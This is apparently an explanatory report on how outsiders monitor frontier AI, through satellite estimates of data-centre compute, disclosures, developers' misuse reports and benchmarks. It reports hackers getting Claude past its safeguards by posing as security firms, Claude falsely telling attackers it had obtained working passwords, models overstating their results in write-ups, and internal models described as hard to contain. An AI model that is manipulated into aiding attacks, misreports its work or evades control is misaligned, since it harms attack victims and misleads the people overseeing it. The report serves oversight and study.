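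Greer's nonprofit, Common Space, wants to build a satellite without government funding for journalists and humanitarian groups. It would need to raise the money and find a country outside American control that would license the satellite. One satellite could not match Planet's daily coverage. Common Space would also have to decide when to withhold pictures, because an image that helps an aid agency find a refugee camp could also help an army bomb it. Its decisions might be fairer than a defence contractor's, but investigators would still depend on its judgment.

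Investigators can reduce that dependence by using evidence other than satellite images. At Minab, satellite images showed the damage, and a video later made it possible to identify the missile. Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict-monitoring group Airwars, worries that people in power increasingly believe reports of civilian harm only when expensive satellite images support them. If she is right, withholding the images can also make it easier to ignore witnesses on the ground.

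## What can outsiders see of frontier AI, and why less than of missiles or reactors?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Developers train and run them in data centres full of specialised chips. The largest data centres can draw as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them as easily as missile silos. Satellites can't photograph a finished model, because it is a computer file. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about the computing power, or compute, behind frontier AI, but much less about what the models can do.

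### From a building site to an estimate

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how researchers find a site and estimate what is inside. They usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

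From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so the researchers look for equipment that a warehouse would not need: rows of cooling units with fans, diesel generators for power cuts, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs, but the researchers buy much sharper images to count the fans on a cooling unit.

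Permits can supply details that a picture can't. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their generators pollute, and the application may give the number of generators, the buildings planned and the owner's name. But companies change their plans after applying, and in some places permits aren't available online.

The cooling equipment is the main clue to a site's power. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site needs enough cooling to match. The researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

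IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to a capacity of about 212 MW.

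Most estimates are less exact than that. Epoch AI reckons its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time, so a site it puts at 500 MW probably has between about 360 and 700 MW. The researchers adjusted the cooling model to fit sites where they had other evidence, so it may be less accurate at new ones. They have also made bigger mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard design, because those buildings have no obvious fans outside.

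Estimating the chips is harder because the roof hides them. If a company has not disclosed which chips a site uses, the researchers assume it installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier. They convert the result into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's speed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows how much such an estimate can change. On 6 November 2026, the figure for a Huawei site at Wuhu in China fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because the researchers had revised the mix of chips, while their estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed.

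The researchers also estimate cost from power, at about $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks. They use the same rate for every site, so the estimates do not reflect differences in local wages, tax breaks or negotiated chip prices.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered 86 sites in September 2026. By December it included an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 per cent). Sites below about 100 MW are easy to miss, and together they could hold many chips. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could spread its chips across many ordinary-looking buildings.

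The researchers also forecast when sites will be ready. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in February 2026. Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Later estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) imply that it reached one gigawatt between early April and mid-June. The forecast was a few months too early, but it gave outsiders notice of the largest AI site in the world.

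### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses the same methods to check companies' claims. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But it had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

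The guide's other case is the original Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the developer had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, pictures from an aircraft hired to photograph the site showed 35. Local people complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The finding needed little interpretation because anyone could compare the turbine count with the permit.

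The guide recommends satellite images more for following construction than for watching a finished site, where little changes on the outside. It also questions whether analysts can reliably find data centres from images without a tip about the location. Its author had contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Outsiders have fewer official documents to work from in China. They are still strongly interested in its data centres, because the United States restricts advanced chip exports to China and wants to know how well Chinese companies manage without them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI sites in the country.

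The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, Cottier and Bye found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move between the satellite's recording of one colour and the next. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also reports cars parked outside one building. The researchers concluded that three buildings were running and that the fourth would start in December 2026.

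To estimate the number of chips, they assumed that Huawei installed the types it had been selling four months earlier and that the racks were about 76 per cent full. The 76 per cent figure was reported for the whole Horinger district and may not be right for Huawei's buildings. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the estimate for Colossus 2, and even the top of the range is only 13 per cent. The conclusion that Horinger is far smaller would therefore hold even if the assumptions were considerably wrong.

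### From electricity to training compute

In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows that by November a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 still had more compute, because its chips do more work per watt.

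An outsider can turn the 946 MW into an estimate of how much training the site could do:

1. Networking and other equipment uses some of the power. Dividing by 1.14, the ratio Epoch AI uses, leaves 830 MW for the AI servers.
2. A stock-market filing by SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, implies that each chip and its share of the server need about 1.9 kilowatts. That gives about 440,000 chips.
3. Each chip can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, using the 8-bit numbers common in training.
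4. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed for large training runs, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption.
5. A run of 100 days, another assumption, lasts 8.64 million seconds.

Multiplying chips by peak speed, utilisation and seconds gives the training compute:

440,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations

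This is about 15 times the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, which produced SpaceXAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But the answer depends heavily on how the company uses the site:

| Share of the site | Length of run | Utilisation | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 30 days | 30% | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| All of it | 100 days | 40% | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
| All of it | 270 days | 50% | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |

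The last row assumes a nine-month run because Epoch AI calculates that longer runs are probably not worthwhile, given that better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. All three results start from the same 946 MW, but the largest is about 45 times the smallest. Better satellite images would do little to narrow that range, because the inputs that differ can't be seen from above.

The 946 MW figure also came only partly from images. SpaceX told investors in its filing how many chips it was installing and how much power they needed, and the researchers used those numbers. They then checked that the site had enough cooling, which they estimated at about 850 MW, and enough electricity, about 900 MW. The images were good evidence that the company had built what it described, but an outsider with only the cooling estimate would have arrived at a figure about 10 per cent lower.

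Estimates of training compute are much less certain for models whose developers disclose little. Epoch AI's most confident estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones by a factor of 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is among the speculative ones.

### Why compute does not reveal capability

The owner of a data centre may not be the company that uses it. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the compute at the older Memphis site, which SpaceXAI still owns. The deal itself would not have changed how the site looked in satellite images.

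Outsiders also can't see whether the chips are training a new model, answering users' questions or standing idle. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no current plans to train models on them. People familiar with the project supplied that information, which no image of the site could have shown. A large new site may not even belong to a leading developer, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half the world's AI compute.

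The final training of released models also takes up a smaller share of compute than many people assume. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) estimates that these final runs took 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's share was the same in 2025, about 5 per cent of its total compute went into the final training of released models.

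Even an exact figure for training compute would not reveal how good a model is. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect Grok 4 lacked other companies' improvements in training methods.

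Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, with a range of two to six. Over two years that is a factor of nine, with a range of four to 36. A data centre could therefore produce a much better model than it did two years ago without any new chips. Developers also improve a model after its main training run, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Neither kind of progress changes the parts of a data centre that outsiders can see, such as the roof, the fans and the substation.

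### How a model differs from a missile or a reactor

Outside analysts' earlier successes, such as finding China's missile silo fields, depended on weapons being large and slow to build. AI has some of these features while companies are building the data centres, but loses most of them afterwards.

| | Nuclear missile | Reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Silos and launchers are visible | Fills a large building | A file, though training it may take a huge site |
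| Materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium for the warhead | Uranium fuel | Chips and electricity, which have many ordinary uses |
| Testing | Radar and heat sensors can track a flight test | Operation may produce steam or warm water | Happens inside computers |
| Copying | Each missile needs its own parts and warhead | Each reactor takes years to build | Takes minutes or hours |
| Dual use | A silo has one plausible purpose | May produce electricity and plutonium | The same model can repair software or attack it |

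Outsiders can use a reactor's power to calculate the most plutonium it could have made, even if they don't know how much of the year it ran. A graphite reactor like the older one at Yongbyon in North Korea makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Running at 20 MW for 300 days, it would make about 6 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. An AI developer's compute limits how many calculations it can do, but there is no fixed rate for converting calculations into abilities.

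An even bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. DeepSeek's V3 consists of 671 billion learned numbers, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. A thief could copy the file without changing the original or the data centre. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and a great many to run thousands of copies at once, so compute remains useful evidence of how widely someone could use a stolen model.

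Missiles and AI differ less in how well outsiders can tell what a site contains. The Federation of American Scientists and the Pentagon still disagree about how many of China's new silos are loaded. But 320 silos can hold at most 320 missiles if each takes one, and a missile's range will not suddenly double while it sits in its silo. A data centre's capabilities can change much faster, because someone can replace a mediocre model with an excellent one by loading a different file.

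### Stronger models inside the companies

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may use such a model to write software, run experiments or help build its successor. Outsiders can't test the model and may not know it exists.

In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

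That month, The Quantum Insider also reported, in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, that a startup called Physical Superintelligence had used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Anyone with the expertise can check the proof, so it is solid evidence of what the startup's system could do. It does not show how much better the non-public model was than a public one, because nobody has published results from the same system using a public model.

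The employees' accounts are better evidence of a gap, since they have seen both kinds of model. But readers can't measure the gap from what the employees told Axios. The most worried employees may be the most willing to talk, and a company may benefit if investors believe it has a better model it hasn't released.

The gap between a developer's internal models and its public ones matters for strategic surprise because a model can affect the world before its release. A developer might use an unreleased model for six months to find weaknesses in software or speed up its own research. Outsiders who judged the developer by its public products would be six months behind without knowing it.

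### Supply chains, filings and leaks

Some of the best clues to AI development come from documents. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so analysts can use sales figures to estimate how many a country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought over 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and those made in China. Counting in H100-equivalents can also mislead, because the about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips that China bought count as only 224,000 H100s, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at serving users.

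Shortages of parts can limit production. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If the assumptions about memory are right, this limit applies wherever Huawei puts its chips, so analysts don't need to find every data centre.

Companies reveal more when they raise money from the public. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies published their research spending before selling shares in Hong Kong. Leaks also help, but analysts can't count on them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing systems and how it trains models.

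### What was public before the DeepSeek shock

On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones at solving problems step by step. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than expected.

DeepSeek had hidden very little. In May 2024 it released a model so cheap to use that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices. On 20 November it offered a preview of its reasoning model. On 26 December it published V3, on which it built R1, for anyone to download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explained how the company had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips and put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million. It also said this figure left out earlier research and experiments, a caveat many people overlooked in January.

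A reader of that report could have calculated V3's training compute a month before the shock. A common rule, which Epoch AI also uses, multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and the number of pieces of text, called tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2 could do that many operations in about an hour. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and their servers needed less than 3 MW, while Epoch AI's database generally covers only data centres of around 100 MW or more. Someone watching for giant data centres would have missed DeepSeek, but could have followed its progress for a year by reading its papers.

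The papers also named the people who did the work. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Emerson Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. This suggested that China could train world-class AI researchers at home, and that restricting visas or chips would not stop them.

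Zegart and Johnston did their study after the shock. Analysts could have begun it in 2024, since several of the papers were already out, but they would have needed a reason to choose DeepSeek. Many Chinese companies published impressive work that year, and it is easy to pick out the right one afterwards, as Wohlstetter found with the signals before Pearl Harbor. A fairer test would be to have analysts rank today's lesser-known developers by their papers and recruitment, then check the rankings a year later.

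This source of warning also depends on companies choosing to publish. DeepSeek had good reasons to publish, because open work attracts researchers and users, but a developer that wanted to surprise its rivals could stop publishing.

### What anyone can test

In one respect, outsiders can learn far more about AI than about missiles. Foreign analysts cannot test-fire a Chinese missile, but anyone with an account can give a released AI model a difficult task and see what it does. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, people can also run it on their own computers, examine its internal workings and retrain it. Researchers around the world can repeat one another's experiments, and specialist groups evaluate the leading models for dangerous abilities.

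When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This works best when the models were trained with similar methods. If the developer has found a much better method, the model's high scores will make the estimate too high.

A test is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model fails to find a flaw in a program, it may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more time. Its developers may not know everything it can do either, and users sometimes discover abilities months after its release.

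Outsiders also can't test a model until it is released. Capable open models tend to follow the leaders fairly quickly, and Epoch AI finds that frontier abilities usually become widely available in less than a year. Outsiders can then study those abilities closely, but the companies that developed them have already had months to use them. A released model shows the least that its developer can do, and outsiders mostly depend on the company or its employees to learn about anything beyond that.

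## What do AI developers' misuse reports reveal?

Anyone can test a released AI model, but usually only its developer can see what other people ask it to do. A misuse report is a developer's public account of people using its models for harmful purposes, such as hacking, fraud, propaganda or spying on dissidents.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the company has published misuse reports since early 2024. It published three in 2025. Its full February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams, covert propaganda and what the company calls China's "cyber special operations". Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came ten months later and describes more than 40 cases. Google and Microsoft also publish threat research. In 2026 Google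 issued a tracker of attempts to copy AI models by harvesting their answers, and Microsoft described a hacking method that also appears in one of Anthropic's cases. The companies have no common schedule or format.

### How a developer catches abusers

Software scans users' requests for signs of harmful work and checks for suspicious accounts, such as those that share a payment card or hide their location. Investigators then read the conversations and look for other accounts belonging to the same people. Outsiders sometimes provide the first clue. Anthropic found two of the nine propaganda operations in its September 2026 report after tips, one from OpenAI and the other from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries.

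The developer bans the accounts and adjusts its filters to catch similar behaviour. It may also warn victims, inform the authorities and send technical details to other companies. Anthropic says it does this "where appropriate", so the company decides who hears about a case.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers had persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic spent ten days investigating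 the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude.

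The percentage leaves out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which was done by people. Suppose Claude spent five hours on each of 30 targets, people spent 15 minutes checking each one, and two programmers spent a combined 320 hours building the system. Claude would have done 95 per cent of the work during the attacks but only 31 per cent of the total. That share would rise if the hackers reused the system.

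Some coverage made the campaign sound bigger than it was. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic had described breaches of at least 30 organisations, but the company had claimed only a handful. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out that Anthropic's website applied the 80 to 90 per cent figure to the whole campaign, while the full report applied it only to tactical operations.

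### What only the developer can see

Security firms usually start with the traces that hackers leave on a victim's computers. An AI developer has logs of hackers' instructions, drafts and failed attempts, and may see them before there is a victim.

Misuse reports can also reveal details of weapons programmes. United Nations panels and outside investigators have often had to reconstruct these programmes from recovered hardware. In 2026 Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A satellite might have photographed the launch, but it could not have shown what the engineers thought the problem was.

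Users also give away secrets without meaning to. Iranian propagandists hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions to Claude. A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, so Anthropic learned what the toxins were and that the researcher wanted to hide this.

Anthropic accidentally received foreign government data that spy agencies would work hard to get. It reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One request exposed working login details for a Russian government database. Another contained surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in the Chinese city of Chengdu, including some outside military sites.

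A developer often can't tell what happened outside its own system. A Turkish company used Claude to run about 1,000 fake social media accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. The company's software recorded millions of views for one official, but Anthropic could not check those figures. Claude's own statements are also not reliable evidence of what an attacker achieved. During the 2025 espionage campaign, it sometimes told the hackers it had obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic needs evidence from the victim or another outsider to confirm a theft.

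### Can anyone check the reports?

Anthropic's November 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise, the kind of technical details Mandiant had published to help other companies find Unit 61398's hackers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that this left defenders with nothing to act on. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had intervened and which tasks AI had really sped up.

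Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. That may have helped those organisations, but it did not let the public check the story. SC Media notes that claims like this normally come with technical indicators, third-party confirmation and government statements. No victim, government or security firm appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence.

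Some of the criticism of Anthropic's account is now outdated. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises experts' view at the time that AI agents could not yet carry out long tasks without human help. Agents have since improved greatly, and the kind of attack Anthropic described has become common. This makes the company's account more plausible but does not confirm the details.

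In the 2026 cases, many Chinese users with apparent links to the state went to considerable trouble to reach Claude, probably because it was better than what they had. That explanation is simpler than the one offered by Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco. She suggested that Chinese spies used an American model, whose developer could watch them, because they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington.

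An official statement may also seem to confirm a developer's report while relying on that report. In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators about an extortion operation run from China in August 2025. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes her as saying the attackers had used "an AI tool" against targets including health services and religious institutions. The operation resembles a case Anthropic published that August, but may be a different one. If it was the same case, Gabbard may have been relying on Anthropic's account.

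Anthropic published many more technical details in September 2026, and outsiders had already investigated parts of several cases.

| Case in the 2026 report | What outsiders could see | What only Anthropic could see |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the station | A Russian speaker used Claude to write scripts and score staff on their political loyalty |
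| Surveillance company S2T | Journalists had described a similar product in 2023, using a leaked brochure | Someone working for S2T, or on its behalf, was building such a system with Claude in 2026 |
| Russian espionage in Ukraine and Europe | Microsoft had described the method used to steal data | AI ran much of the operation and rebuilt hacking tools when security software detected them |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | About 70 sites, some of which posted near-identical articles within three minutes | A single Claude account produced the articles |

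In each case, outsiders could check that an operation or product existed but had to trust Anthropic's account of what Claude contributed. This matters because the company's main claim is usually about how much AI helped.

### Warning, advertisement and argument

Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, so they don't show how common each kind of abuse is or whether it is increasing. The company gave one broader figure, about 35 biological research projects, from a review of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have military uses.

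Which countries appear in misuse reports depends on the companies' rules as well as users' behaviour. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, probably came from China. Anthropic bars users in China, Russia and Iran, so it can ban them without proving harmful intent. But in its 2026 report, Anthropic also accuses people working for the United Arab Emirates (an American partner) and companies in France and Turkey. That is a wider range than Maschmeyer and colleagues found in security firms' reports. However, a government agency whose contract allows it to use a model for spying would not be breaking the rules, so it would probably never appear in a misuse report.

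A report can warn the public while also helping the company that publishes it. A story about state hackers relying on Claude advertises the model's power to customers as well as warning defenders. Anthropic used the November 2025 case to argue that security teams should adopt AI themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2025) begins with the company's plan for American AI policy, and its June report begins with the company's advice to the White House.

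Anthropic's commercial interests are clearest in the part of its 2026 report about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of doing this without permission, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone. It argues that the resulting models lack Claude's safeguards. This is a real safety concern, but the models also compete with Anthropic's products.

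The report's timing also attracted suspicion. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the report came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers resigned over the industry's handling of AI risk. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified".

Parts of the report are embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes them more believable, since a company writing only to impress investors would probably have left them out. Claude first refused but then helped a student at a Chinese police academy identify ten private citizens for police "control". In a network of deceptive dating apps, it kept playing its romantic characters even when some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic's biological filter, which the company had designed to block different risks,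 largely failed to impede two projects involving toxins.

### What the reports miss

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't see their requests and has no account to ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further design work but not the surveillance, because the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic noticed the project only because the consultant had used Claude to build it.

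Resellers hide users differently, by opening accounts under false names or using stolen access keys, then selling the access to people whom the developer would refuse. One reseller's account carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. Activity under a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner. A French-speaking activist used AI to hack European political groups for a month, accessing it only with stolen keys.

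Some business customers also pay for services that don't keep their conversations, which protects confidential work but leaves investigators little to examine. One platform used such a service to give virologists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Abusers can also spread their work across several companies' models, and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was seeing this more often. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described an apparent surveillance operation that had also used, or tried to use, another American lab's model. Unless developers share what they find, each may see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

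Nobody knows how much abuse developers fail to detect, but outside tips could help them estimate it. Suppose a company finds 40 operations itself, while outsiders independently report ten, four of which the company already knew about. The company had found 40 per cent of the outsiders' cases. If it finds the same share of all operations, there are about 100 in total, and about 54 are known to neither side. The true number would probably be higher, because both sides find conspicuous operations more easily. Developers could publish how many tips concern cases they already know about, which would be more informative than listing more of the operations they caught.

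### Britain's warning in November 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hears about attacks from their victims, so its evidence does not depend on developers' logs. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors reported attackers using software that lets AI agents do much of the work. The agency said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

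This agrees with what Anthropic wrote in September. The company described familiar kinds of attack that AI had made faster and cheaper, and said that state spies, criminals and lone activists were all using similar systems. It had predicted in November 2025 that the techniques would spread, so organisations that took the prediction seriously had almost a year to prepare.

The agreement only partly supports Anthropic's reports. The NCSC gave no count of attacks, and its staff may have read developers' reports before deciding what to look for. Its own messages were also hard to reconcile. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that AI was helping people find far more software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The agency may have written its annual review before the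 autumn figures came in. It may also have meant attacks on newly discovered flaws, while the later notice concerned old ones.

The November notice also shows that developers may be missing much of the misuse. The NCSC linked the rise largely to freely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Developers have no logs of the open models and often can't identify the people behind the resold access. If attackers keep moving to open models and resold access, developers could report fewer cases even as attacks increase.

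### Do misuse reports count as outside monitoring?

An outside monitor must be independent of both the government and the organisation it watches. An AI developer meets that test when it exposes Russian spies or a French propaganda business. It resembles a security firm with an unusually good view of the attackers, and its findings can give governments information they lack.

A developer's misuse report about its own product is self-reporting. Anthropic chooses the cases, holds the logs and judges how much Claude helped. It says it found no misuse of its most capable Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation, and it credits their safeguards for much of the absence of hacking cases. But Anthropic may have failed to detect misuse of those models, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The reports also focus on customers, so they reveal almost nothing about how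 a company's unreleased models behave or what its own staff do with them.

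## Who monitors frontier AI from outside, and what have they found?

Outsiders need sources other than an AI developer's misuse reports to learn how the developer itself behaves or what its unreleased models do. Some monitors use only what the public can see or buy. Others work with the developer's permission. Journalists often rely on employees who talk without authorization.

### Testing what anyone can use

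Benchmark testers give many models the same tasks and publish the scores. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Testers need no permission to do this, and their rankings make it harder for a developer to publicise only the tests on which its model scores well.

Epoch AI, which also tracks data centres, found that an OpenAI model scored much lower on release than OpenAI had announced. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had compiled. Outsiders could not test the released model until the following April, and Epoch AI's own test then gave a score of about 10 per cent. The announcement was not necessarily false, since OpenAI may have used a different version of the model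 and let it compute for longer, and the two sets of problems were not identical.

Epoch AI published a harder test on 7 October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Tests of this kind quickly lose their value because new models soon learn the answer.

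### Checking disclosures and promises

Stanford researchers and their colleagues run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how much compute they used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though some of the fall may be due to the new questions and companies the researchers added that year. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A company earns the same point for disclosing a worrying fact as for disclosing a reassuring one, so a high score does not indicate safety.

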